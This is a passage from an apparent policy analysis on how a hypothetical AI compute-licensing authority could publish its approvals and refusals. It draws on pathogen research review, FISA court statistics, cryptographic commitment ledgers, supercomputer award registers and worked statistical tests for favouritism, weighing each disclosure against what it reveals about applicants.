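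More precise criteria would help without revealing any particular experiment. The 2026 policy replaced lists of pathogens with a broader judgement of risk, which covers new dangers better but gives reviewers more room to treat similar proposals differently. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt an objective, transparent framework with defined criteria. Outsiders could then at least ask whether two refusals were based on the same criterion.

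The policy also moves publication decisions earlier. A project's risk plan may require researchers to warn journal publishers before submitting a paper, and agencies can make such measures a condition of funding. In 2011 the advisory board first saw the bird flu papers after the experiments were over, when the researchers wanted credit for them. An AI authority and a company could likewise agree before a training run on what the company may publish afterwards.

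### Whether a denial is itself a signal

If reviewers turn down a named line of research, even without explaining why, a hostile reader may conclude that experts expected it to work. For pathogens, this conclusion had some basis, because NIH's peer reviewers had found all four projects scientifically sound before the department considered their dangers.

How much a reader learns from a refusal depends on how often the authority refuses applications for reasons other than hazard. Suppose outsiders give a training method a 10% chance of producing a dangerous capability. The authority refuses 80% of the methods that would do so, and 30% of the others because of poor security or incomplete paperwork. A refusal published without reasons then raises their estimate to 23%. If the authority refuses only 5% of the harmless methods, the same refusal raises it to 64%.

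Giving "hazard" as the reason for a denial would often reveal more than publishing the denial alone. Yet outsiders need the reason to judge whether the authority is consistent, so it would usually be better to limit what is revealed by describing the work more broadly than by hiding the reason. ASPR discloses that reviewers rejected a project in 2024, but withholds the proposal because NIAID did not fund it. Readers learn that someone wanted to do research the reviewers considered too dangerous, but not which virus or method it involved.

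However, this rule was not designed around hazard. The group rejected part of a project in 2019, and ASPR names that project because NIH funded the rest. The project has the name of a large network of influenza research centres, which reveals little about the rejected experiments. A more descriptive title could have revealed a good deal.

Leaving only the hazardous refusals out of a register would not work either. If competitors knew that a company had applied in March and saw no approval or denial in the register by December, they could guess the reason. The authority would have to treat all refusals alike, for instance by publishing totals on a fixed date. Even totals conceal little when there are very few cases. The US review group received no referrals from 2020 to 2023, so a total for 2024 would have described a single project.

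The objection is weaker where the danger is already well known. The 2026 policy lists seven broad kinds of result that the government considers dangerous, so a specialist would learn almost nothing new from a refusal that mentions only one of them. The objection is stronger for an unexpected discovery, such as a training method that needs far less computing power, because others might not look for it unless they knew it existed.

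Revealing that an unexpected method exists could do more damage in AI than in biology. Someone who learns that an altered virus is possible still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, while an AI developer with enough chips could test many variations of a method in software. If the authority controlled most of the chips, it could also refuse imitators, but it could not stop covert projects or runs below its threshold. *AI 2040* accepts that most algorithmic progress will leak. An authority that does not accept this has a good case for withholding the description of an unexpected method, but not the date of the refusal, the size of the run or the reviewers' conflicts of interest.

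### From pathogens to AI models

The American policy does not ban most AI work on biology. It prohibits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, only when the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A company would therefore not normally need the new body's approval to train a biology model, but a federally funded laboratory could come under the policy if it planned to make what the model had designed. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

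AI companies have begun to use outside reviewers for such information. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, examined the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio published the results of what it called the first external review of its kind. The public could therefore read an independent opinion without seeing the hazardous material.

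## Surveillance orders: published counts and proofs about sealed files

Readers of SecureBio's opinion had to trust that SecureBio had judged the hidden section properly. The public has to place similar trust in the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court meets in secret and keeps its files sealed, but the public can see how many applications it grants, changes and denies. In 2018, five researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a way to prove certain facts about sealed court files without opening them. An AI authority could adapt that method.

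### What the court decides and publishes

The court applies the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The government needs an order from one of the court's judges to wiretap or search a suspected foreign agent. The judges also review the yearly renewal of a larger programme under Section 702 of the act, in which agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual orders. Usually only the government appears before the court, though the judges sometimes appoint outside lawyers to advise them. They appointed five in 2024, and the courts published their names.

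The court's opinions are published selectively and often late. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, notes that the March 2025 approval of the Section 702 programme became public that September. A year later, a judge renewed the programme but objected to some of the tools agencies used to search the collected messages. According to The American Prospect (2026), the public knew of this ruling only because The New York Times reported it.

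Some figures are deliberately vague. The government says it targeted between 500 and 999 people with electronic surveillance orders in 2025, of whom between zero and 499 were "United States persons". Companies that receive orders are also allowed to publish figures, but only in broad bands, so a company that reports 0–499 orders may have received none or several hundred.

Even a single number can be kept secret for weak reasons. The courts' report for 2024 at first left out how many Section 702 certifications the government had submitted, although it disclosed that the court had modified three. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, the executive branch no longer considered the number submitted classified by June 2025, and the courts restored it.

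The Justice Department (2026) gave Congress two sets of counts for 2025, its own and the courts':

| Outcome in 2025 | Justice Department: final applications for electronic surveillance | Courts: proposed applications for surveillance or searches |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

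The department reported that the court approved every application and changed 3% of them, while the courts reported that 39% were changed or at least partly denied. Both counts can be accurate because the department counts only what happens after it files the final version of an application.

### Why a low denial count is ambiguous

In *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and an earlier letter enclosed with it, Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained what happens before that point. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff phones the Justice Department with questions and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the department what the judge is inclined to do, and the department can add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the draft unchanged or drop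 the request.

The department leaves an application that it abandons after such a warning out of its statistics, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts it as denied. In 2025 the department filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches, three fewer than the courts counted, so the three denials were probably drafts it had abandoned. An AI authority could also count applications abandoned after a warning as denied, to avoid the gap that withdrawals leave in Britain's export statistics.

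The courts' count still omits part of the review. If the government adds evidence in response to a judge's questions but the proposed order doesn't change, the court records no modification. Walton's letter used a broader definition that included changes to the information the government had provided. It reported substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months, a figure that is not comparable with today's.

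Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that the letter could be read in two opposite ways. The court was demanding changes, but its staff also met government lawyers as often as two or three times a week, which could suggest they were working together. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the percentage was "practically useless" without knowing what the court had objected to.

Two courts can publish the same number of denials but approve very different numbers of unjustified applications. Suppose a careful government submits 257 applications, four of them unjustified, and a strict court denies three of the four. A careless government submits 257 with sixty unjustified, and a lax court denies only three of the sixty. Both courts would publish three denials, but the strict court would have approved one unjustified application and the lax court 57. An auditor who reread 50 randomly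 chosen approvals from each court could expect to find about eleven unjustified ones from the lax court and probably none from the strict one.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The court changed or denied, at least in part, 26% of applications for surveillance and searches in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the applications worse.

### What reviewers found behind the counts

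In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications, and they appeared in the annual statistics as ordinary approvals. The judges could not have noticed facts that the FBI had left out.

Other problems arose after approval, so a count of applications granted and denied could not have shown them. The FBI may search messages collected under Section 702 for information about Americans, but each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that department lawyers who checked these searches found a growing number of violations from about 2016.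 In 2018 the court held that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Constitution, yet significant violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that the FBI has admitted improper searches for information on people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020.

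The inspector general found far fewer violations in the year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, and most were clerical mistakes such as typing errors. The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the earlier problems, but warns that one year is too short to show that the improvement will last.

Even a count of the searches themselves has been unreliable. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in 2021, about 200,000 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023. Part of the drop occurred because the FBI began to report roughly how many people it had searched for instead of how many searches it had run. The reported number was 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. But Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, written by critics who want the FBI to obtain warrants, explains that one filtering tool let agents look up Americans' messages without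 logging a search. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024, but the FBI did not disable it until early 2025, so the true totals for both years are unknown.

### Three cryptographic tools

Frankle, Park and colleagues designed the system in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018) for ordinary criminal investigations, in which judges order technology companies to hand over users' data. They suggest it could also be applied to the surveillance court. Judges often seal such orders for a limited time and then forget to unseal them. Police and prosecutors can also misuse these orders. In 2016, for example, the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to wiretap a love interest.

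In the proposed system, judges, investigators and companies post entries to a public ledger and cannot edit or delete them afterward. Most entries are cryptographic commitments, which fix a document's content without revealing it.

Suppose the document is the single word "denied". The court adds a long random number, puts both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards to the word or find another document that gives the same code. Without the random number, a reader could calculate the codes for "approved" and "denied" and see which one matched. To open the commitment, the court releases the word and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

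A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row. In the MIT system, an investigator can similarly prove that the email address in a request to a company is the one the judge approved, without revealing either address. The proof is a short file that anyone can check.

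Joint computation lets several offices calculate a total without showing one another their figures. Say that offices A, B and C have denied 4, 7 and 2 applications. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Secret figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 9 | −8 | 3 | 4 |
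| From B | −5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| From C | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| Published sum | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 |

The three published sums add up to 13, the correct total, and a single part reveals nothing about the figure it came from. Office A can work out that B and C have nine denials between them, but not how many each has. With only two offices, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's, so joint totals would not keep an American and a Chinese licensing office's figures secret from each other unless other countries took part.

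The researchers built a prototype and measured its cost on one computer with 16 processor cores:

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Store a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Produce a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Check a proof | A few milliseconds, or about a third of a second if it refers to 1,000 commitments |
| Add up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
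| Count how many of about 250 judges exceeded a threshold | Tens of minutes |

This overhead is small for statistics that come out once or twice a year. The figures for 1,000 judges depend on a shortcut: each judge splits a number among the twelve regional appeal courts, which do the calculation. The judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts is honest and its server is secure. The tests used invented data and simulated the judges on a single machine, so they do not show how the system would work in real courthouses. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose writing inspired the design, called it a "proof of concept" in an announcement by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

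### A denied workload

Suppose a company applies on 3 March to train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the authority refuses on 20 May because the training method would make dangerous capabilities much cheaper. The authority could commit separately to each part of the decision record, so that it can later open one part without the others:

| Part of the record | What the authority could prove while it is sealed | When it could open it |
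|---|---|---|
| Application | The reviewers assessed the version the company submitted | To auditors at once; to the public once the method is widely known |
| Requested FLOP | The run was below the published limit | With the next annual figures |
| Assessments | Two authorised reviewers signed before the decision | To auditors at once |
| Ground for refusal | It is on the published list of grounds | After a fixed delay |

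The MIT prototype can prove only that someone knows what is in a commitment, or that two commitments have the same content. Frankle and colleagues suggest extending it to comparisons such as "less than" and "signed by same court". The proofs about FLOP and signatures would need similar extensions.

The company would receive the random number for its own application as a receipt. It could then confirm that its application was on the ledger and show if the authority later substituted another version. The ledger would also have exposed the unmarked changes that BIS made to its published reasons for denying steel exclusions, because the new text would not have matched the original code.

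A sealing date must appear next to each commitment, so that anyone can see if the authority is late to unseal the ground for refusal and ask for it. For a dangerous method, the authority may have to renew the seal for decades, and the commitment must stay secure against computers that do not exist yet. For such cases, Frankle and colleagues recommend a type of commitment that no amount of computing power can break.

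Officials can also prove that they followed secret criteria, though this is harder. Goldwasser and Park's earlier paper, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to show that officials' recorded actions are consistent with laws the public cannot read. The NSA director could use this method with the classified American benchmarks for AI models, by committing to a threshold and then proving that every company's model faced the same one. This would address suspicions of unequal treatment without telling developers which score to stay below.

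Posting a commitment reveals that an application exists. Frankle and colleagues worry that a single entry from a judge in a quiet district could warn a criminal group, and suggest that judges sign as unnamed members of a larger group of courts. Group signing would help an AI authority less, because it would have so few applicants. The authority could instead post entries in batches on fixed dates, so that their timing would not match a company's known plans.

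### What a valid proof can't show

A commitment can be valid even if the document is false. If the FBI had committed to its applications to wiretap Carter Page, the ledger would have shown that nobody had altered them and that the judge had approved those exact versions, but the applications would still have omitted facts. An AI developer that understated its model's expected capability could also produce valid proofs.

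Readers of the ledger also cannot tell whether it is complete. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology alone can force people to record what they do. Their main safeguard is that each participant can report another's missing entry, which fails if an investigator and a company conspire. Use of the FBI's filtering tool could go unrecorded even without a conspiracy, because the FBI did not treat it as a search. In the AI case, a company would complain if its application went missing, but not if it had secretly received permission. The ledger would also have no entry for an applicant whom an official had discouraged by telephone.

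Applying a rule consistently does not make the rule fair. The authority could prove that it had refused every applicant who used an unlisted training method, and the proof would be correct even if officials had compiled the list to suit one developer.

The MIT design also assumes that judges follow the procedure honestly, and it mainly checks whether investigators and companies obey court orders. That assumption is reasonable for catching a forged signature but less useful against favouritism, where the main suspect is the official who decides. An AI authority would also need applicants and outside auditors to check its own entries.

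### Proofs about the computation itself

So far the proofs concern documents. Using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the chips then ran the approved workload would take much more computation. The largest documents in the MIT tests were 1,232 bytes long, and comparing two of them takes a few million simple steps at most. A training run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP takes at least 10^15 times as many. Cryptographers have used zero-knowledge proofs to show that small neural networks ran correctly, but producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the network. Nobody appears to have produced one for a complete training run of the size that would need a licence.

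Some recent work avoids this problem by recording data and checking it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the 2026 paper mentioned at the start, is about fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips. A fingerprint, like a commitment, is a short code that stops matching the data if someone changes it. Inspectors could later compare the operator's records with the fingerprints and rerun parts of the workload.

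Inspectors could rerun a random sample of a run's segments instead of the whole run. If an operator had replaced 1% of the segments with undeclared work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the replaced segments. Inspectors would have to allow for small rounding differences between chips, which a dishonest operator might try to exploit. They would also need the trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart described, unless they could read the code themselves, as under the MIRI draft.

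### The work left for auditors

People with access to the files would still have to judge whether an application was truthful, whether two methods were similar enough to deserve the same answer, and whether the criteria favoured someone. The ledger would let them choose cases at random from the full list of entries, so the authority could not steer them towards its best files. They could also use the commitments to check that nobody had rewritten a file after the decision.

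This oversight can be fragile. The FBI's internal audit office, set up in 2020, was always understaffed. In March 2025, its employees learned that the FBI would merge the office into another division and abolish the post of its head. Heavy auditing can also discourage legitimate work. Some FBI employees told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made colleagues less willing to search the data. Under similar auditing, reviewers of AI applications might refuse or delay difficult cases.

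A shared ledger would let rival governments each use their own auditors if they could not agree on one team. If American and Chinese auditors drew separate samples from the same list, neither side would have to rely on cases the other had selected.

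## What each field of a workload register reveals

Auditors who sample a sealed ledger can open the files behind it, but everyone else must rely on the fields the authority publishes. Several public bodies already publish lists of who has received computing time, although nobody designed them to expose favouritism.

### Lists of supercomputer awards

The US Department of Energy gives researchers time on its fastest public supercomputers through a yearly competition called INCITE. INCITE (2025) announced 75 winners for 2026, and OLCF (2025), the Oak Ridge centre that runs one of the machines, reported 143 proposals.

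INCITE (2026) publishes a fact sheet on each winning project, which gives its title, the researchers and their institutions, the discipline, the machine, a summary of the research, and whether the project is new or a renewal. It also gives the allocation in node-hours, where a node is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up the machine. One project received 1.3 million node-hours on the Aurora supercomputer, partly to train a model that could help find new antibiotics. The fact sheet names a researcher at Sorbonne University as its leader, but OLCF's announcement names one at Qubit Pharmaceuticals. Anyone comparing how universities and companies fared would have to guess which group this project belongs to, so an AI register should state who the legal applicant is.

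The 68 unsuccessful proposals appear only as the difference between two totals. According to INCITE (2024), the programme releases no part of a proposal without the lead researcher's permission. Applicants receive the reviewers' reports but not the ratings or rankings, and they can appeal over procedural or clerical errors. A rejected applicant therefore knows what the reviewers criticised, but not whether a successful proposal had the same weaknesses.

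About 52% of INCITE proposals succeeded for 2026, although INCITE's policies say that between a quarter and a third of new proposals usually succeed. Renewals of existing projects probably explain most of the difference. Outsiders can't check this, because they can see which successful proposals were renewals but not which rejected ones were. INCITE may also grant less time than a researcher asked for, and the fact sheets give only the amount granted. An AI authority could approve every request but halve the runs of applicants it disliked, and a register that listed only the amounts granted would show a 100% success rate for everyone.

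Companies may apply to INCITE for proprietary work. They go through the same review but pay the full cost of the computing, while other users pay nothing and are expected to publish their results. Other programmes are stricter. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives American researchers access to computing for AI, posts the lead researcher's name and affiliation and the project's title and abstract. In its first call, it barred proprietary information from requests, required publishable results, and sent anyone who expected their work to produce commercial intellectual property directly to the computing providers. ACCESS, another American programme for researchers, does not support proprietary or confidential work.

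These lists can be public partly because applicants with secrets go elsewhere. If an authority controlled most of the world's advanced AI chips, those applicants would have no alternative.

The NAIRR pilot also shows why a register needs more outcomes than "approved" and "denied". FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that 50 projects had received positive reviews, but there were not enough resources for all of them, so about fifteen presumably missed out. If a register of pooled compute listed them as denials, readers might think the authority considered those projects dangerous.

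EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, publishes its board's decisions to approve selected proposals. Its *Documents* page includes one from 17 November 2026 on computing time. For a 2025 grant competition on international cooperation in AI, it attached a ranked list of the proposals it had retained and sent applicants their evaluations by letter. A public ranking would need to include rejected proposals to help outsiders notice if an authority had approved a lower-ranked applicant ahead of a higher-ranked one.

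INCITE (2026) now asks every applicant to its 2027 competition for a short paragraph suitable for the public, which becomes the first draft of the fact sheet if the project wins. An AI authority could copy this change and ask developers to write their public descriptions when they apply. A developer would then have to decide what it could safely disclose before it knew the outcome, and could not later withdraw the description to avoid the embarrassment of a refusal.

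### The European database and training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a public database of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers register their own systems, so the database lists products rather than official decisions. Under Article 49, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that has fewer fields and that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

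The area of use determines which systems go in the closed section, so officials don't have to decide case by case. This makes it harder for them to hide a particular company as a favour, but it conceals routine systems along with sensitive ones. An AI authority with a closed section for defence work could at least publish the number of entries in that section.

Under the Act, a provider must register a system in one of the listed areas even if the provider decides that the system is not high-risk. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Legislators kept the duty and only simplified the information required, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters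 into force today* (2026).

That was a sensible choice, because the entries show who has claimed an exemption. A compute register could similarly list the runs that applicants declared too small to need approval. The European entries may take some time to appear, however. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, the main duties for the listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

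Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using the Commission's template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries and found all but the one for Microsoft's Phi good enough. As of March 2026, they had found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, though some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data elsewhere.

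Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of a period when the Commission could not yet enforce the rule. The work involved is unlikely to be the reason, since small open-source teams had managed it. The researchers' count predates the amendments of July 2026, which allow the EU's AI Office to demand information from the companies and fine them. An approving authority could more simply refuse to consider an application until the developer had filled in the public fields.

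### A worked test for favouritism

Suppose an authority has decided 200 requests, 100 of them from applicants linked to a member of its governing council (for example, applicants based in that member's country). It approved 80 of the linked requests and 60 of the others.

A two-proportion test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. Overall, 70% of requests succeeded. If every request had had this same 70% chance, the difference between the two groups would typically vary by about 6.5 percentage points:

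√(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.065

The actual difference of 20 points is about 3.1 times as large, a ratio called z. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about twice in a thousand such registers. But if each group had filed ten requests, and the authority had approved eight from one group and six from the other, z would be about 1.0. Chance often produces a gap of that size.

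Researchers usually treat a z above 1.96 as significant, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no true gap. They would need about 81 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between approval rates of 80% and 60%. A 10^25 FLOP threshold would have produced about thirty decisions. With fifteen in each group, the chance of detecting the same gap would be roughly 22%. The authority would have to approve about 92% of one group and 47% of the other before outsiders had an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

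Like the tariff study, this test requires data on denials. If the register listed only approvals, 80 for linked applicants and 60 for others, readers could not rule out that the second group had filed only 75 requests and had the same 80% success rate. Leaving out withdrawals could give the same false impression, for example if 25 of the 40 unsuccessful applicants in the second group had withdrawn before a decision.

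A public register would also lead to false accusations. Outsiders could compare applicants by characteristics such as nationality, size, ownership and donations. If they made twenty independent comparisons of a fair authority's decisions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Before looking at the data, they should state which comparisons they plan to make, and they should demand stronger evidence if they make many. The z of 3.1 would just pass a standard correction for twenty comparisons.

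### Adding the risk class

Even a gap that chance cannot explain may have an innocent cause. Suppose the linked applicants mostly asked for low-risk runs and the others mostly asked for high-risk ones:

| Requests | Linked applicants approved | Others approved | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 72 of 80 | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| High risk | 8 of 20 | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| All | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | They differ: 80% and 60% |

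The authority treated both groups identically within each risk class, but the totals show the same 20-point gap as before. A register that omitted risk class would make this authority look biased.

However, officials could use the risk class to hide favouritism. Suppose both groups had really filed 40 low-risk and 60 high-risk requests, and officials had marked 40 of the linked applicants' high-risk requests as low-risk. If they then approved 90% of everything marked low-risk and 40% of the rest, the register would contain the figures in the table. To catch this, outsiders would need the facts that determine the class, such as the size of the run and whether the training data includes biological sequences. The authority could also publish the class the applicant proposed next to the one the reviewers chose.

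### What outsiders could infer

Each field that makes the test more reliable also discloses something about the applicant:

| Field | What outsiders could check | What else they could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's name | Links to officials, owners and donors | That the company plans a new model or service |
| Country | Bias by nationality | The company, if the country has only one large developer |
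| Risk class | Whether similar requests had similar outcomes | That a refused request involved something dangerous |
| FLOP requested and granted | Whether the authority cut some runs more than others | Cost and expected performance |
| Number of chips, start and end dates | Whether the declared FLOP is plausible | The FLOP, if the authority withholds it |
| Dates of application and decision | Whether some applicants waited longer | When the company was ready to train |
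| Outcome and ground | Success rates and consistency | Weaknesses in the company's security or method |

Withholding a single field may achieve little, because readers can often calculate it from the others. Suppose the authority hides the size of a training run but publishes that it used 1,000 H100 chips for 20 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format common in training, and in practice developers might achieve 40% of that. Twenty days is 1,728,000 seconds, so the size of the run is:

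1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1,728,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP

A reader who knew only that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their maximum speed would still get a range of 5.1 to 8.5 × 10^23, which is precise enough for a competitor to estimate the cost. Similarly, anyone who knows Aurora's speed can convert INCITE's node-hours into an upper limit on a project's computation.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), describes this hardware-based method and another based on the model's parameters. A common rule of thumb for the second method is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens would also need about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. To hide the size of a run, the authority must therefore also hide or blur the number of chips, the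 dates, and the size of the model or of its dataset.

### Bands, delays, pseudonyms and suppressed counts

An authority could publish ranges instead of exact figures. The run above might appear as "10^23 to 10^24 FLOP", with 300 to 3,000 chips for 10 to 100 days. At 40% of maximum speed, that many chips running for that many days could perform anywhere from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, so the chip and day ranges would not narrow the published FLOP range. Readers could still make the simple comparison of success rates by counting approvals and denials.

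Bands make it harder to account for differences between requests. If the authority in the example had classed runs below 3 × 10^23 FLOP as low-risk and larger ones as high-risk, a single band from 10^23 to 10^24 could merge the two classes and bring back the misleading 20-point gap. The band limits should therefore match the limits in the authority's rules.

Delaying publication would protect a company's release plans and still leave all the information available for the eventual test. An authority that decided forty requests a year, twenty from each group, would need about four years to reach 81 per group, or five if it delayed publication by a year. By then, a company that the authority had treated unfairly might have gone out of business. A cryptographic commitment posted on the day of the decision would at least prevent officials from changing the entry before publication.

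Replacing names with pseudonyms would weaken the test more, because outsiders could no longer match applicants to donations, owners or former officials. The authority could add labels such as "linked to a council member" to the pseudonyms, but readers would have to trust it to apply them honestly and could test only for the kinds of favouritism the labels covered.

If a company keeps the same pseudonym for all its requests, one careless press release could identify all its entries. If it gets a new one each time, readers can't tell which requests came from the same company, so they may overestimate the strength of their evidence. Suppose each group in the example consisted of five companies that had filed twenty requests apiece. The authority's opinion of a company would probably influence all its decisions about that company, so those decisions would not be independent. A correlation of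 only 0.1 between decisions about the same company would reduce z from 3.1 to about 1.8, which is no longer significant.

Finally, the authority could publish only aggregate counts and leave out small ones, as statistical offices often do to protect individuals. Suppose it suppresses every count below five. In the small version of the example, it would publish the eight linked approvals and the six others but withhold the two linked denials and the four others. The linked applicants' success rate could then be anywhere from 67% to 100%, and the others' from 60% to 100%, so readers could not tell which group had done better. If the authority also published that each group had filed ten requests, readers could recover the denials by subtraction, so it would have to suppress those totals too. In the large version, broken down by risk class, only one of the eight counts of approvals and denials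 would be below five.

### Why few applicants weaken every safeguard

All four measures work best when many applicants look alike. Suppose 30 companies apply, and the register gives each one's country (one of five), the size of its run (one of three bands) and whether it wants training or inference. These fields allow 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, an average of one company for each, so pseudonyms would conceal very little. With 3,000 companies, the average would be 100 for each combination.

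An authority with thirty applicants could publish only six combinations if it wanted to leave an average of five companies in each. It could keep the size bands and the type of workload, for example, but it would have to drop the country. Brazil could then no longer check whether the authority had favoured American or Chinese applicants.

A delay also hides less when there are few applicants. If only one company releases a large model in the following year, readers can match it to the entry as soon as the register comes out. Wider bands would make the match less certain, but they would also remove detail from a test that already had only a 22% chance of detecting a 20-point gap.
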